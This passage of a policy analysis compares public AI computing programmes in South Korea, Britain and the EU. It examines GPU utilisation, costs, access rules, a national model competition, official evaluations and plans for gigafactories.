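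This should recover abandoned allocations but will not fix most ordinary waste. A laboratory could keep 16 GPUs while running them all at 21%, which is the work of fewer than four fully used GPUs. If a fifth of the pool runs at 10%, and the agency moves those chips to users who run them at 60%, the pool's utilisation would rise by ten points, to about 62%. That would still be short of 70%, the level at which the April guide lets users ask for extra chips. The share of the pool running below 20% is unknown, because the 51.8% is a single figure for all of its chips.

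A rule based on utilisation also rewards users for keeping their chips busy with pointless work. The guide already forbids programs that only raise a chip's load, such as GPU Burn, and the agency will have to enforce that ban more strictly once users can lose their chips. A more promising change is that, from 2027, reviewers will check whether applicants have training data and people to operate the GPUs before approving them.

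The agency will apply these rules to a larger pool. It expects to have 16,832 GPUs for government use in 2027, which it counts as equal to 23,688 B200s. The ministry awarded a contract worth about 2 trillion won for some of the new chips to Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group in June 2026, according to 최 (2026), *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. The ministry proposed raising its AI computing budget by 85%, from 2.08 trillion won in 2026 to 3.85 trillion won in 2027, although it could not yet explain why its existing GPUs were underused.

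### The national centre in Haenam

The government's largest building project is the National AI Computing Center in Haenam, a rural county on the south-west coast. KOACC, a company whose private shareholders are led by Samsung SDS, will own and run it. The government's April 2025 plan expected the centre to open by 2027, but construction began on 3 August 2026 and service is now due to start at the end of 2028. 한 (2026), in *국가AI컴퓨팅센터 GPU, B200 확정 아냐…최신 AI 반도체 도입*, reports a plan for 15,000 GPUs with a 40-megawatt power supply. The ministry has not chosen a chip model, which is sensible more than two years before opening. KOACC also hopes to offer some capacity from an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027.

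Two tenders failed because the terms did not attract companies, which delayed the project before it needed a building or a grid connection. The government then cut the public stake from 51% to 29% and dropped a requirement that half of the chips be domestic by 2030. The Samsung SDS group was the only bidder in the third round. Public investors are putting in 116 billion won of the 400 billion won in share capital (김, 2026, *정부, 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 할인 기준·공공성 확보 장치 '비공개'*).

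These concessions have made it harder to tell what the public is buying. Citing confidentiality clauses and trade secrets, the ministry refused to tell a lawmaker what discounts universities and startups will receive, how many directors it can nominate, or what penalties KOACC would face for ignoring its policy goals. KOACC has not decided how many GPUs to reserve for public use, though one of its managers has said that government and public users will come first. Because private shareholders own 71% of KOACC, it is also exempt from parliamentary and state audits. Outsiders would therefore struggle to notice if the centre filled up with customers that would otherwise have rented from Samsung SDS directly, which could happen.

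The pool was also late. The government planned to start supplying its GPUs in October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October*, but users only began to receive them in March 2026. The five-month delay is about a tenth of a four-year service life.

South Korea's computing plan dates from early 2025, and President Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, took office that June. His government kept both the GPU purchases and the national centre and is now trying to spend much more. This contradicts the prediction that new governments drop their predecessors' projects. It could still fit Robinson and Torvik's theory, which predicts that a successor will abandon only projects that benefit the other side's supporters, because the plan's beneficiaries include universities, startups and Samsung, which do not belong to one party.

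### A knockout competition for national models

The science ministry also wants South Korean models that do not depend on foreign ones. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project started in 2025 with five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. Each team must train a model from scratch and let others use it commercially. The ministry gives them computing, data and grants, and eliminates teams after each round of tests.

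In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen model in its own, and the judges decided that this broke the rule on independence. The ministry then held an extra call, which let the startup Motif Technologies join late (정, 2026, *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*). Motif was out by 18 August, when the ministry sent LG, SK Telecom and Upstage through to the third round. It plans to choose the final two at the end of 2026 (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026, *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’*).

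서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the scores for the second round:

| Test | Points available | Best score | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 |
| Benchmark from a government agency | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 |
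| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 |

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from around the world, runs the only test here that the ministry did not organise. Motif scored 47 on its index, the highest of any South Korean model, according to 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*. Since 47% of 25 points is 11.75, the ministry seems simply to have scaled the index. If so, the three surviving teams averaged only about 35 on it. The government agency's benchmark barely separated the teams, which suggests it was too easy.

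정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다* reports that vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had lost on usability, which carried considerable weight. Motif led the other teams by an average of about three points on the index, while five points separated first from last on the two user tests, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*. The user tests could therefore outweigh Motif's lead, and the opinions of 234 people were enough to eliminate the model that led the index.

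That choice is defensible if the aim is a model that Koreans will use, because a model can score well on benchmarks and still be unpleasant to work with. But people who try several chatbots briefly may be judging polish, which a team can add in a few weeks, while a large gap in capability takes much longer to close. Ryu himself called the differences between the teams very small. The ministry has promised more B200s to the three remaining teams.

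### Who paid for A.X K1?

A strong entrant may need little of the state's computing. SK Telecom obtained its own GPUs to train A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for any one token. According to CNAS, the company trained it on 1,024 H200s at first and 1,536 later, for about 73 days. SK Telecom did receive grants from two government agencies, which have not disclosed the amount.

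The training run took between 1.8 million and 2.7 million GPU-hours. A common rule of thumb, multiplying the active parameters by the number of training tokens (about 10 trillion here) and then by six, gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). At the September 2026 hourly rent for an H200, the computing would have cost $8 million to $12 million. A national telecom operator could afford that, so the state's main contributions were probably the data, the grants and the deadline.

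The state-owned pool had enough spare GPU-hours to do the same job. If 48.2% of its GPUs were idle throughout September, about 3.5 million GPU-hours went unused that month, most of them on B200s, which are faster than the chips SK Telecom used. The ministry could not simply have switched the idle chips over, because they were spread among many users and probably several sites, and a large training run needs its chips on one fast network. But the comparison suggests that the total number of GPUs was not what limited South Korean model-building.

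Public computing matters more for teams that don't own large numbers of servers. The April 2025 plan set aside 157.6 billion won to rent 2,000 GPUs for the model project, and startups such as Upstage and Motif are the entrants least able to replace that support. Motif beat LG and SK Telecom on the independent index, which is the best sign that the support may have helped. Measuring how much it contributed would require the GPU-hours that each team drew from the government and from its own machines.

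There is much less evidence that people use these models than that the models can pass tests. Anyone can download A.X K1 and use it commercially, but that doesn't show how many people do. Two days after the second round, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the project should now put use in industry and daily life ahead of scores, 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "GPU만 꽂는 데이터센터 안돼...국산 NPU 실증·글로벌 진출 지원*. He expected widespread use to begin with "AI for Everyone", a programme due at the end of 2026. Universities and small companies that build services on the national models will have to run them elsewhere, because the state-owned pool's rules let them use its GPUs only for research and training.

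## Britain's AI Research Resource

Unlike South Korea, Britain gives researchers a set number of hours on shared machines. The largest, the Isambard-AI supercomputer, runs at more than 90% of capacity, according to Olson (2026) in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a Hopper-generation GPU with an ordinary processor. It opened in July 2025 alongside Dawn, a University of Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs. Together they formed the first stage of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a £250 million government programme that gives researchers and small companies free computing.

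### Two finished machines and a cancelled one

The government announced £225 million (about $300 million) for Isambard-AI in November 2023, and University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* gives the same figure for the finished machine. In an article reprinted by Zigzag Digital Associates (2025), Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, said that construction took 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years. His team ran the stages in parallel and put the servers in a prefabricated building. This fits the prediction that the hardware would cost about what the government expected. There was a small delay, as UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* had told researchers to expect the machines in early 2025. (UKRI is the national research funding agency.)

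Isambard-AI was lightly used at first. Its first 168 chips were ready in summer 2024, and from January to early June 2025 almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours on them, roughly 16% of what the chips could have supplied. However, the operators were still testing the system.

In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of the third machine, a national supercomputer costing about £800 million. Labour shelved it in August 2024, a month after taking office, along with £500 million for expanding AIRR, saying the Conservatives had never budgeted for either. In June 2025 Labour revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. Edinburgh's current supercomputer, ARCHER2, opened in 2021 with an intended life of five years, so the pause took ten months from the time left to replace it.

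Robinson and Torvik's theory explains this badly. The Conservatives held none of Edinburgh's five parliamentary seats when they chose the city for the project, and Labour held four when it cancelled the project. A tight budget is a simpler explanation. Labour also kept Isambard-AI, which was already under construction.

### A budget of hours

AIRR is open to academics, public bodies and small or medium-sized companies. Their projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit it. *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes three access routes, and University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* adds a fourth for large scientific projects. The table converts each allowance into the number of GPUs it would keep in use for its full duration, and into its rental value at October's price of $2.74 an hour for an H100.

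| Route | Meant for | GPU-hours | GPUs running constantly | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users | Up to 10,000 in three months | 5 | $27,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 in three months | 9 | $55,000 |
| Innovator | Larger research partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 in six months | 11 to 34 | $137,000 to $411,000 |
| AI for Science | National research missions | Up to 1 million | Depends on duration | $2.7 million |

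UKRI discourages hoarding by requiring Gateway users to use their hours within three months of the award, without deferring the start date. A team that pauses loses its own time, but other users can run jobs on the chips. The application portal also sets up accounts and storage automatically once a project is approved, so teams lose little time to paperwork.

About three quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, mostly small ones. The government has also guaranteed time to its AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, and to Sovereign AI, a public venture fund that gives startups money and computing.

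### How busy, and with whose work?

Olson does not define the 90%, but it is probably GPU load, since the operators keep the rest free to prevent long queues. There seems to be no equivalent public figure for Dawn. Isambard-AI's £225 million comes to about £41,000 per GPU. Over four years at 90% load, with the running cost assumed in the earlier formula, a used GPU-hour costs about $2.40, slightly less than the October rent for an H100 and far below the $6.70 estimated for South Korea's pool.

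Even a fully used machine could be a waste if its users would otherwise have rented computing themselves. The best evidence is a May 2026 survey, reported by Olson, in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work they could not have done without free access. The true share is probably lower, because users who want access to stay free have a reason to say they need it. But a high figure is believable, because few academics could spend $27,000 on even the smallest allowance.

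The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* says that every call for access has been oversubscribed. That is weaker evidence, because people ask for more of anything that is free. McIntosh-Smith told Olson, correctly, that charging a fee would push out some socially valuable projects, but charging companies a small fee, as South Korea does, would show how much they value the computing time.

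The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used the machine to show that a few hundred corrupted training documents are enough to compromise a model. A team led from University College London has used it to train models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. Bristol's supercomputing centre grew from nothing to about 35 staff in two years, and their skills will outlast the chips.

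### What the official evaluation found

In February 2025 the government hired the consultancy London Economics to evaluate AIRR for about £265,000. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the evaluators had to find out what went well or badly in delivery and whether the programme improved access to computing, which was meant to lead to more scientific output, a skilled workforce and safer AI. They drew partly on a survey of users. The contract ended in March 2026, less than nine months after the full machines opened, which is too early to see most scientific results.

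*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises London Economics' findings, which the government published in November. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and counted 414 projects from 43 British universities, the heaviest users. Bristol's count of around 1,000 projects in Isambard-AI's first year also includes companies and public bodies, and covers a longer period. The vast majority of surveyed users said the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access, and about two fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

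The two-fifths figure does not measure how much innovation AIRR caused. Users chose to apply, reviewers picked the applications they thought best, and such teams would have produced some innovations with other computing or on other projects. The survey would need a comparison group to separate these effects. If 40% of users reported an innovation, and so did 30% of similar teams that AIRR turned away, access would account for about ten percentage points. The government already has a list of applicants who narrowly missed out, because reviewers rank applications by quality and every call is oversubscribed. Following those teams for two or three years would cost little and be far more convincing than another survey of successful applicants.

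London Economics also found that capacity met demand during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to reach the system's limits as Sovereign AI began allocating time to startups. This seems to conflict with Bristol's account of constant oversubscription, but both can be right if the evaluators considered the projects AIRR turned away too weak to count as unmet demand.

### Six pounds for every pound

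A companion report by London Economics gives a central estimate of £6 returned for every £1 of Britain's public investment in AI computing. This is mostly a forecast, because work on the report ran from December 2025 to March 2026 (Contracts Finder, 2025), when Isambard-AI had been open for less than a year.

An earlier London Economics study suggests how such estimates are made. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (2025) found a return of £8.30 per £1 for the Edinburgh machine. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent*, the benefits were £4.2 billion, including £3.7 billion from academic research. The costs were £100 million for the computer and £400 million for the research done on it. The research benefit is about nine times the research funding, probably because of a multiplier, an estimate of how much the wider economy gains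 from each pound of public research.

If the £6 has the same make-up, about £5.30 of it comes from research. These assumptions would change it most:

- **What would have happened anyway.** If half of the research benefits would have arisen without the machines, the return falls to about £3.40. Halving the multiplier has the same effect.
- **How long the chips last.** If the estimate assumes five years of use and the chips are worth running for only three, the return falls to about £3.60, assuming the government pays nearly all of the costs at the start.
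- **Which costs count.** The ARCHER2 study included the researchers' grants. Dividing the same benefits by the cost of the computer alone would have given £42 per £1, so two estimates that treat grants differently are not comparable.

Even the first two changes together leave a return of about £2, so the investment probably pays off if public research is worth roughly what the multiplier implies. But almost any public research would pay off on that assumption. The government needs to know whether £225 million spent on GPUs does more than the same amount spent on grants, which the £6 figure does not measure. Taken at face value, that figure is lower than the return on ARCHER2, which is mainly a machine for conventional simulations.

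A more conservative estimate values the free computing time at its rental price. With the running costs above, Isambard-AI would return about £1.14 per £1 over four years. The other £5 or so in the higher estimate depends on the research being worth much more than the computing it uses.

### Does Britain need four million H100s?

The government also commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to estimate demand. Salmon reports that the firm put Britain's current demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. Meeting that demand would take about 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running constantly, since each would supply 8,760 hours a year.

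That is far more than Britain could house. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so these chips would need 5.3 to 6.4 gigawatts. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* puts all of Britain's computing capacity at about 1.8 gigawatts, much of it unsuited to AI, and says the country will probably miss its target of 6 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030. Newer Blackwell chips do more arithmetic per watt but would still need more than 3 gigawatts.

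The cost is also implausible. At $2.74 an hour, Britain would spend $90 billion to $110 billion a year on AI computing, more than 2% of its national output.

In the same study, Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's current demand for advanced computing. Fifteen percent of 33 billion H100-hours is about 5 billion, but Isambard-AI and Dawn together have fewer than 6,500 GPUs and can supply at most 57 million GPU-hours a year, about a ninetieth of that. The Cambridge upgrade described below does not come close to filling the gap. The 15% therefore probably describes where survey respondents get their computing rather than a share of total hours.

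Foreign data centres could account for part of the demand, since British companies use American clouds and chatbots heavily. The total may also include computing that people say they would like but would never pay for. Technopolis based its work partly on a survey and warns that the way it invited people probably led to too many responses from users of national facilities. That bias affects the 15% directly, and could also distort the total if Technopolis scaled up the answers of unusually heavy users to the whole economy.

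Meeting the 2031 forecast of 1.1 trillion H100-hours would take about 125 million H100s, which would draw more than three times Britain's peak electricity demand. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, found that much of the capacity of Britain's existing data centres is unused. Some of that space may be unsuitable for AI, but so much unused capacity is hard to reconcile with a shortage of millions of chips. The queue for Isambard-AI is a better reason for the government to expand AIRR than this forecast.

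### Ageing in sixteen months

Isambard-AI ranked 11th and Dawn 92nd on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2025. A year later they were 15th and 117th. Isambard-AI is as fast as when it opened, so it fell because other countries built new machines. The list also misses many private AI clusters and ranks machines on high-precision arithmetic that AI training rarely needs. The older supercomputer ARCHER2 shows more clearly how fast hardware ages. It opened only four years before Isambard-AI, but a single Isambard-AI cabinet outperforms all of ARCHER2, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*.

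Dawn aged faster than its ranking suggests. In January 2026 the government announced a sixfold upgrade at Cambridge (DSIT 2026, a science ministry press release), and in August it added the chip maker AMD to AIRR's list of partners. By November the official *AI Research Resource* page offered time on a Cambridge machine called Zenith and no longer mentioned Dawn, so Dawn was part of the national service for at most about sixteen months. Dawn may have been replaced sooner because few AI developers write software for its Intel GPUs. But the Cambridge team kept its site and users, much as RIKEN did when it replaced the K computer.

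### Would twenty times as much be enough?

The government plans to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 for a little over £1 billion. Twenty times Isambard-AI would equal about 109,000 H100s. The budget works out at just under £10,000 for each additional H100 equivalent, less than a quarter of the unit cost of Isambard-AI. For the budget to suffice, the price of computing would have to fall by about 25% a year from 2025 to 2030. Chips have improved at roughly that pace, so the plan is feasible, but the budget leaves little room for buildings, power or another shortage.

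The government's target of a twentyfold increase in AIRR capacity over five years requires growth of 82% a year. A minister confirmed in April 2026, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that there was no growth in the first nine months. Zenith adds capacity, but a sixfold increase at Cambridge would raise the total to only about 1.8 times its 2025 level, even if Dawn's chips counted the same as Isambard-AI's. Technopolis expects demand to roughly double every year, so by its forecast AIRR would slowly fall behind demand even if the government met its target.

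AIRR is already far behind the leading companies. Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a single site in Tennessee, about twice the number of H100 equivalents AIRR is due to have in 2030. McIntosh-Smith told Olson that Britain can still build models that are "good enough" for many uses, and the startup Cosine is using Isambard-AI to train a model for banks and defence companies.

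The expansion might be too large for academic research. Applicants to some calls have asked for ten times the available computing time, so a twentyfold increase could satisfy all of them, even with access still free, and leave chips idle. The number of applicants will probably grow, but the government could avoid overbuilding by buying in stages and checking how heavily each machine is used before ordering the next.

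Grid connections may determine how quickly it can do so. A House of Lords committee opened an inquiry into Britain's computing infrastructure, including grid connections, in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026). Bristol is ahead because its team has already secured ten times as much power for a larger machine in the field opposite Isambard-AI, and now needs the money to build it.

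## The European Union's AI Factories and gigafactories

The European Union gives researchers and small companies time on public supercomputers, much as Britain does. For its largest sites, it plans instead to have private companies build and own the machines and governments buy some of the computing time. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, runs both programmes.

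### Two tiers

AI Factories are public supercomputers with staff who help people use them. There are 19, plus 13 "antennas" that also support startups and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, puts the size of each factory at up to 25,000 H100 equivalents.

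Gigafactories are meant to be about four times as large as AI Factories. In 2025 the European Commission planned five, each with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents, and a €20 billion fund to cover about a third of their capital cost. EuroHPC opened bidding on 30 July 2026 under the terms in its *Tender Specifications* (2026). By then the plan had grown to seven sites, most of which could be smaller.

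| | AI Factory | Medium gigafactory | Large gigafactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| H100 equivalents | Up to 25,000 | At least 25,000, later 75,000 | At least 40,000, later 100,000 |
| Owner of the machines | Public bodies | Consortium led by industry | Consortium led by industry |
| EU share of the machine's cost | Half, in the case of LUMI-AI | Up to 17% | Up to 17% |
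| EU money committed per site | Varies | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money after 2027 | Varies | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

These sizes are smaller than they sound because they are counted in H100 equivalents. EuroHPC counts a B200 as 3.2 H100s and one of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips as about 7.3, so a large gigafactory could reach 100,000 with fewer than 14,000 Rubin chips. At the same rates, the 7,848 B200s in South Korea's state-owned pool equal about 25,100 H100s, just enough for the first stage of a medium gigafactory. The first stages of all seven sites add up to 220,000 H100 equivalents, no more than the number of Nvidia chips Anthropic uses in Tennessee.

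### Governments as customers

The EU will pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match that. Together they would usually cover about a third of the equipment cost. The consortium pays the rest, as well as the building and running costs. Governments get computing time for their money, but no share of the site.

Public payments begin when the site passes a technical audit and continue for five years. The consortium has up to 18 months from signing to pass. If the site is later half empty, the owners bear most of the loss. This protects taxpayers much better than South Korea's outright purchase did, although governments might still come under pressure to rescue a failing site.

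EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, or roughly €30 billion for all seven. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the EU has committed only about €1 billion of this. Another €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have not yet adopted. The second stage, which depends on that budget, accounts for 380,000 of the 600,000 H100 equivalents in the plan, or nearly two thirds.

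A large site could in theory receive €1 billion from the EU over both stages, but it may not reach that maximum. At 17% of the equipment cost, EU funding would total €1 billion only if the equipment cost about €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC's estimate of the cost of an entire site.

EuroHPC calls the public sector an "anchor customer", meaning one whose long-term contract makes a data centre safe to finance. But the contract would use little of the site's capacity. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, the €200 million that the EU and a member state commit to a medium site would buy about 85 million GPU-hours, or 8% of what 25,000 H100s could supply in five years. Even at half that price, it would buy only about 15%, and the owners would have to sell the other 85% to other customers.

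### The AI Factories at the end of 2026

JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is the most powerful machine in the AI Factory network, with about 24,000 H100 equivalents. It ranked fifth in the world in June 2026. Other factories use older EuroHPC supercomputers while they wait for new ones. The launch statement says EuroHPC has "deployed" twelve supercomputers, but EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* says only that it has procured twelve.

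New AI machines are arriving slowly. EuroHPC chose the 19 factories in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025, and signed its sixth AI Factory procurement contract around the start of September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). That contract, for LUMI-AI in Kajaani, Finland, came 17 months after the consortium behind the factory launched.

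LUMI-AI will cost €387.8 million, split equally between EuroHPC and the consortium. The supplier is Bull, the French computer maker that once co-owned Numergy, one of the two failed cloud companies in the Andromède plan. France has since renationalised Bull, and LUMI-AI is its first major deal under state ownership. Bull will assemble the system in Europe, but the chips are MI430X GPUs from AMD, an American company.

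AMD chips carry the same kind of software risk as Dawn's Intel GPUs and the lesser-known Chinese brands. The risk is lower in Kajaani because the existing LUMI supercomputer there also uses AMD GPUs, so its users and support staff have years of experience with them. The new machine will go into a data centre that already has power and cooling, which should make it easier to build than a gigafactory on an undeveloped site.

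Other factories will be far smaller. In spring 2026 EuroHPC JU was still seeking a supplier for the Dutch factory's machine, which had an estimated budget of €64.1 million. At Isambard-AI's price per GPU, that would buy about 1,350 chips. Even if newer hardware gave three times as much computing per euro, the Dutch machine would have the computing power of about 4,000 H100s, a sixth of the 25,000 that officials and analysts quote as the upper limit.

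Access is by application. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech national supercomputing centre, lists these routes:

| Route | Deadlines | Decision within | Length of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Every month | 3 weeks | 12 months |
| AI for Science and collaborative projects | About every two months | 1 month | 6 months |
| Regular | March and September | 4 months | 12 months |
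| Extreme scale | May and October | 6 months | 12 months |

Companies can also apply through separate AI Factory calls. The slower routes suit a climate simulation planned years in advance better than a startup's training run. A team that just missed the May deadline for extreme-scale access could wait until the following April for an answer, which is almost a quarter of a GPU's four-year life. Others keep using the chips during that time, so the delay hurts the applicant more than the operator.

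Chip usage is much harder to establish. The official entry for JUPITER gives its speed, components and world ranking, but not industry's share of the time or the hours that users requested, received or used. There seems to be no public total for the network either, so the factories' usage can't be compared with Isambard-AI's 90% or South Korea's 51.8%. This matters because JUPITER alone could supply about 210 million GPU-hours a year, nearly four times as many as Isambard-AI and Dawn combined. Every ten percentage points of idle time on it would waste computing worth about $58 million a year at October's rental prices.

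### A slow start for the gigafactories

Many companies seemed interested in the Commission's plans at first. An informal call drew 77 proposals, with possible sites in at least ten countries, according to IT Pro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. In September 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming". But companies can express interest at almost no cost and without committing to a price.

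Binding bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. Three weeks before that, the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived. That is weak evidence of low interest, since companies usually submit large tenders in the final days. The next change is more telling, because it shows that some governments had endorsed the programme before they had the money for it. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their share.

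The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December, and EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027. If they sign by the summer, the first gigafactories could open as late as the end of 2028, almost four years after the Commission announced the plan.

France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*, which would match the EU's first payment to one medium site. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal is offering up to €200 million for a site in the port town of Sines, enough to match the EU's first payment to a large site. The article also quotes the head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce saying that German investors worry about bureaucracy.

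Bidders for large sites also had to offer binding prices, for a contract that can run for six and a half years, only days after the reported collapse in multi-year GPU rents. A consortium that based its prices on the old rents could struggle to finance its site. If it wins at those prices, governments could pay well above the market rate for years.

### Who would fill a gigafactory?

Sieker argues that the Commission has focused on supplying computing and neglected demand for it. He starts from what different users need.

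| Work | Typical users | Cluster needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a large model | A few leading AI developers | Thousands of chips on one fast network, usually at one site |
| Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a trained model using feedback | Leading developers | Often as much computing, but it can be split between sites |
| Fine-tuning an existing model on specialist data | Companies, startups, universities | Moderate |
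| Inference for reasoning models | Anyone with a popular AI service | Potentially very large, and it can be split between sites |

Companies that build clusters for leading developers usually secure the customer first. A cloud company often leases space in a data centre before construction ends, which shows investors that the demand exists. Other sites rent smaller amounts of computing power to many customers. The Commission described gigafactories as places to train and deploy frontier models, which suits building for a leading developer. But Sieker found only one leading developer in Europe, the French company Mistral. By October 2025, Mistral had trained two of the 36 models worldwide that were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

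A rough calculation supports his concern. At 40% of their rated speed, 25,000 H100s could train a model using 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days, so even the first stage of a medium gigafactory could train around 30 such models a year. Leading developers now do much larger training runs and also use many chips for experiments. Still, a European site that relied on pre-training would need several more companies like Mistral, or one that grew enormously, to keep its chips busy.

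Mistral is also building its own data centres, starting with one south of Paris for a computing service it announced in 2025. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy about 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for that site, and it has announced a €1.2 billion investment in a second one in Sweden. By EuroHPC's conversion table, the chips for the French site alone equal about 63,000 H100s, two and a half times the first-stage minimum for a medium gigafactory. Mistral's spending shows demand for AI computing in Europe, but it also means that the most obvious anchor customer for a gigafactory may not need one.

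Sieker therefore recommends that gigafactories serve many smaller customers. They would have to offer more than bare chips, because specialist GPU clouds already rent those cheaply. He suggests onboarding, ready-made software and continuing support. He also wants bidders to estimate their future workloads and show commitments from users.

His case against relying on one large developer is strong, but he has less evidence for the alternative. He writes that demand from smaller users, which would have to fill capacity equal to several hundred thousand H100s, is difficult to assess. France's Andromède clouds were also meant to serve many ordinary business customers, and they failed.

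The call for bids follows some of his advice. Half of the computing time that governments buy at medium sites, and 40% at large ones, must go to finished services, such as models that an office can use without AI engineers. The rest is for managed development tools and direct access to the chips. Judges also score each bid's market strategy and its existing commitments from customers and investors.

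But the scoring also rewards size. A medium bid earns 5 points for offering 25,000 H100 equivalents in the first stage and 25 points for offering 50,000. Flyvbjerg warned that competitions like this favour the most exaggerated proposals. A consortium risks its own money, which should limit the exaggeration, but a bidder that expects a public rescue has less reason to avoid it.

Supporters say the computing has to come first. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, calls access to computing on this scale a "strategic necessity" as AI development accelerates (w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*). The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get chips (*EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*). Sieker's own account gives this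 view some support. Industry's share of the world's AI computing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and American and Chinese companies operate about 95% of the commercial part. But he also blames Europe's weak position on a lack of talent and data, which a gigafactory would not fix.

The bidders make a similar argument about trust. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a joint bid by Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the energy storage firm Skeleton and the GPU cloud companies Verda and Nscale. Nokia's Mikko Hautala said that "Europe's AI ambitions depend on infrastructure it can trust." Some European banks, hospitals and ministries would probably pay extra for that. But all five companies sell computing, networks or equipment and none is a leading AI developer, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how many customers the gigafactory would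 attract.

The most likely tenants may be American. The rules let large foreign cloud companies rent part of a gigafactory and run it themselves, exempt from the overall sovereignty conditions, though the site must still screen their users. Gaia-X similarly let Amazon and Google become members. Renting to these companies could keep a gigafactory full and its investors solvent, but it would also make the site hard to distinguish from a data centre that Microsoft might have rented without public support. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the scheme as "public money as guaranteed demand".

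Independence from American software is also some way off. Bidders are expected to have a European-controlled software stack running within four years of opening, by which time the first chips would be near the end of their useful lives.

### Scale, borders and power

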